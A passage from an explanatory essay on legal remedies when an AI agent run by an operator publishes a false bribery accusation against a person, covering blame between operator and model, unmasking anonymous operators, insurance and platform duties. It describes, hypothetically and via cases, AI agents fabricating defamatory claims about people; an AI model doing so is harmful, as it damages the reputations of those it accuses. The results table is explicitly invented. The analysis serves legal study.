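The third row could also involve the old model. If the old model made up the bribery claim in September and saved it in its notes, the new model may only have repeated it. Without a dated copy of those notes, the date of the model change would then be misleading.

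More than one cause may have contributed. If the logs contain everything the harness sent to the model, an expert could rerun the request 100 times with each combination of instructions and model. The following results are invented:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 0 false accusations | 3 false accusations |
| Ana's instructions | 2 false accusations | 30 false accusations |

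Here Ana's instructions and Ben's new model together make a false accusation far more likely, though neither would explain much alone. That would support dividing the blame, provided both Ana and Ben were careless. The test shows what the agent tends to do, but it can't establish what happened on 10 October, and it can't be run if the old model is no longer available.

A claim against the new model's developer would be uncertain. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement in an answer to a journalist. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the accusation. Carla's case differs because readers of a finished blog post may never see such warnings.

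### Unmasking an anonymous operator

If Ben is anonymous, Carla can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order the blog's host to identify him. The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, so courts usually examine the claim first. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set out an influential test:

1. The plaintiff tries to notify the anonymous speaker and gives them time to object.
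2. She identifies the exact statements she is suing over.
3. She shows that they would amount to a valid legal claim.
4. She produces some evidence for each element of the claim.
5. The court weighs the speaker's right to anonymity against the strength of her case and her need for the name.

California's test, from *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), also requires notice and evidence but omits the final weighing. English courts can make a similar order, called a Norwich Pharmacal order, against a company that has become mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing.

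The host may know only an email address and the network addresses used to log in. Carla would then need further orders against the email company and the internet or cloud provider. She should ask who logged in on 10 October as well as who registered the account, because the registration details could be Ana's. Federal law generally lets these companies disclose subscriber records to a private litigant but not the contents of messages, so she would have to seek Ben's instructions to the agent from Ben.

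Carla also has to act quickly. California allows one year to sue for defamation, and companies may delete login records much sooner. Even an early court order might not have identified MJ Rathbun's operator, because GitHub may never have had the operator's name.

### What if the operator can't pay?

Suppose Carla identifies Ben, but he is bankrupt or lives in a country that won't enforce a Californian judgment. Tracing him will then do little to get her compensation from him, but there are other ways to compensate her or stop the agent.

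Governments could require insurance for agents that can do serious damage, as they do for cars. An insurer would want to know about a sale or a new model, so its records would also show who ran the agent and when. Some operators would ignore the requirement. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund could pay Carla even if nobody found Ben, though careful operators would bear much of the cost.

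**Duties on platforms and importers.** A blog host can remove the post no matter where Ben lives. In the EU, a host that knows about illegal content can lose its protection from liability if it doesn't act promptly. American law gives hosts more protection. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's Supreme Court held that a lawyer could not force Yelp to remove reviews, even though she had won a defamation judgment against their author. If a defective product comes from outside the EU, the EU directive lets an injured person claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

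The model company can revoke Ben's access by closing his account, and services can refuse the agent's credentials. Neither step depends on his wealth, location or name. But he could switch to an open-weight model or register again.

Identifying Ben also protects Ana. If the login records and a signed handover statement show that he controlled the agent on 10 October, Carla has less reason to sue Ana, even though Ana's name is still on the account.
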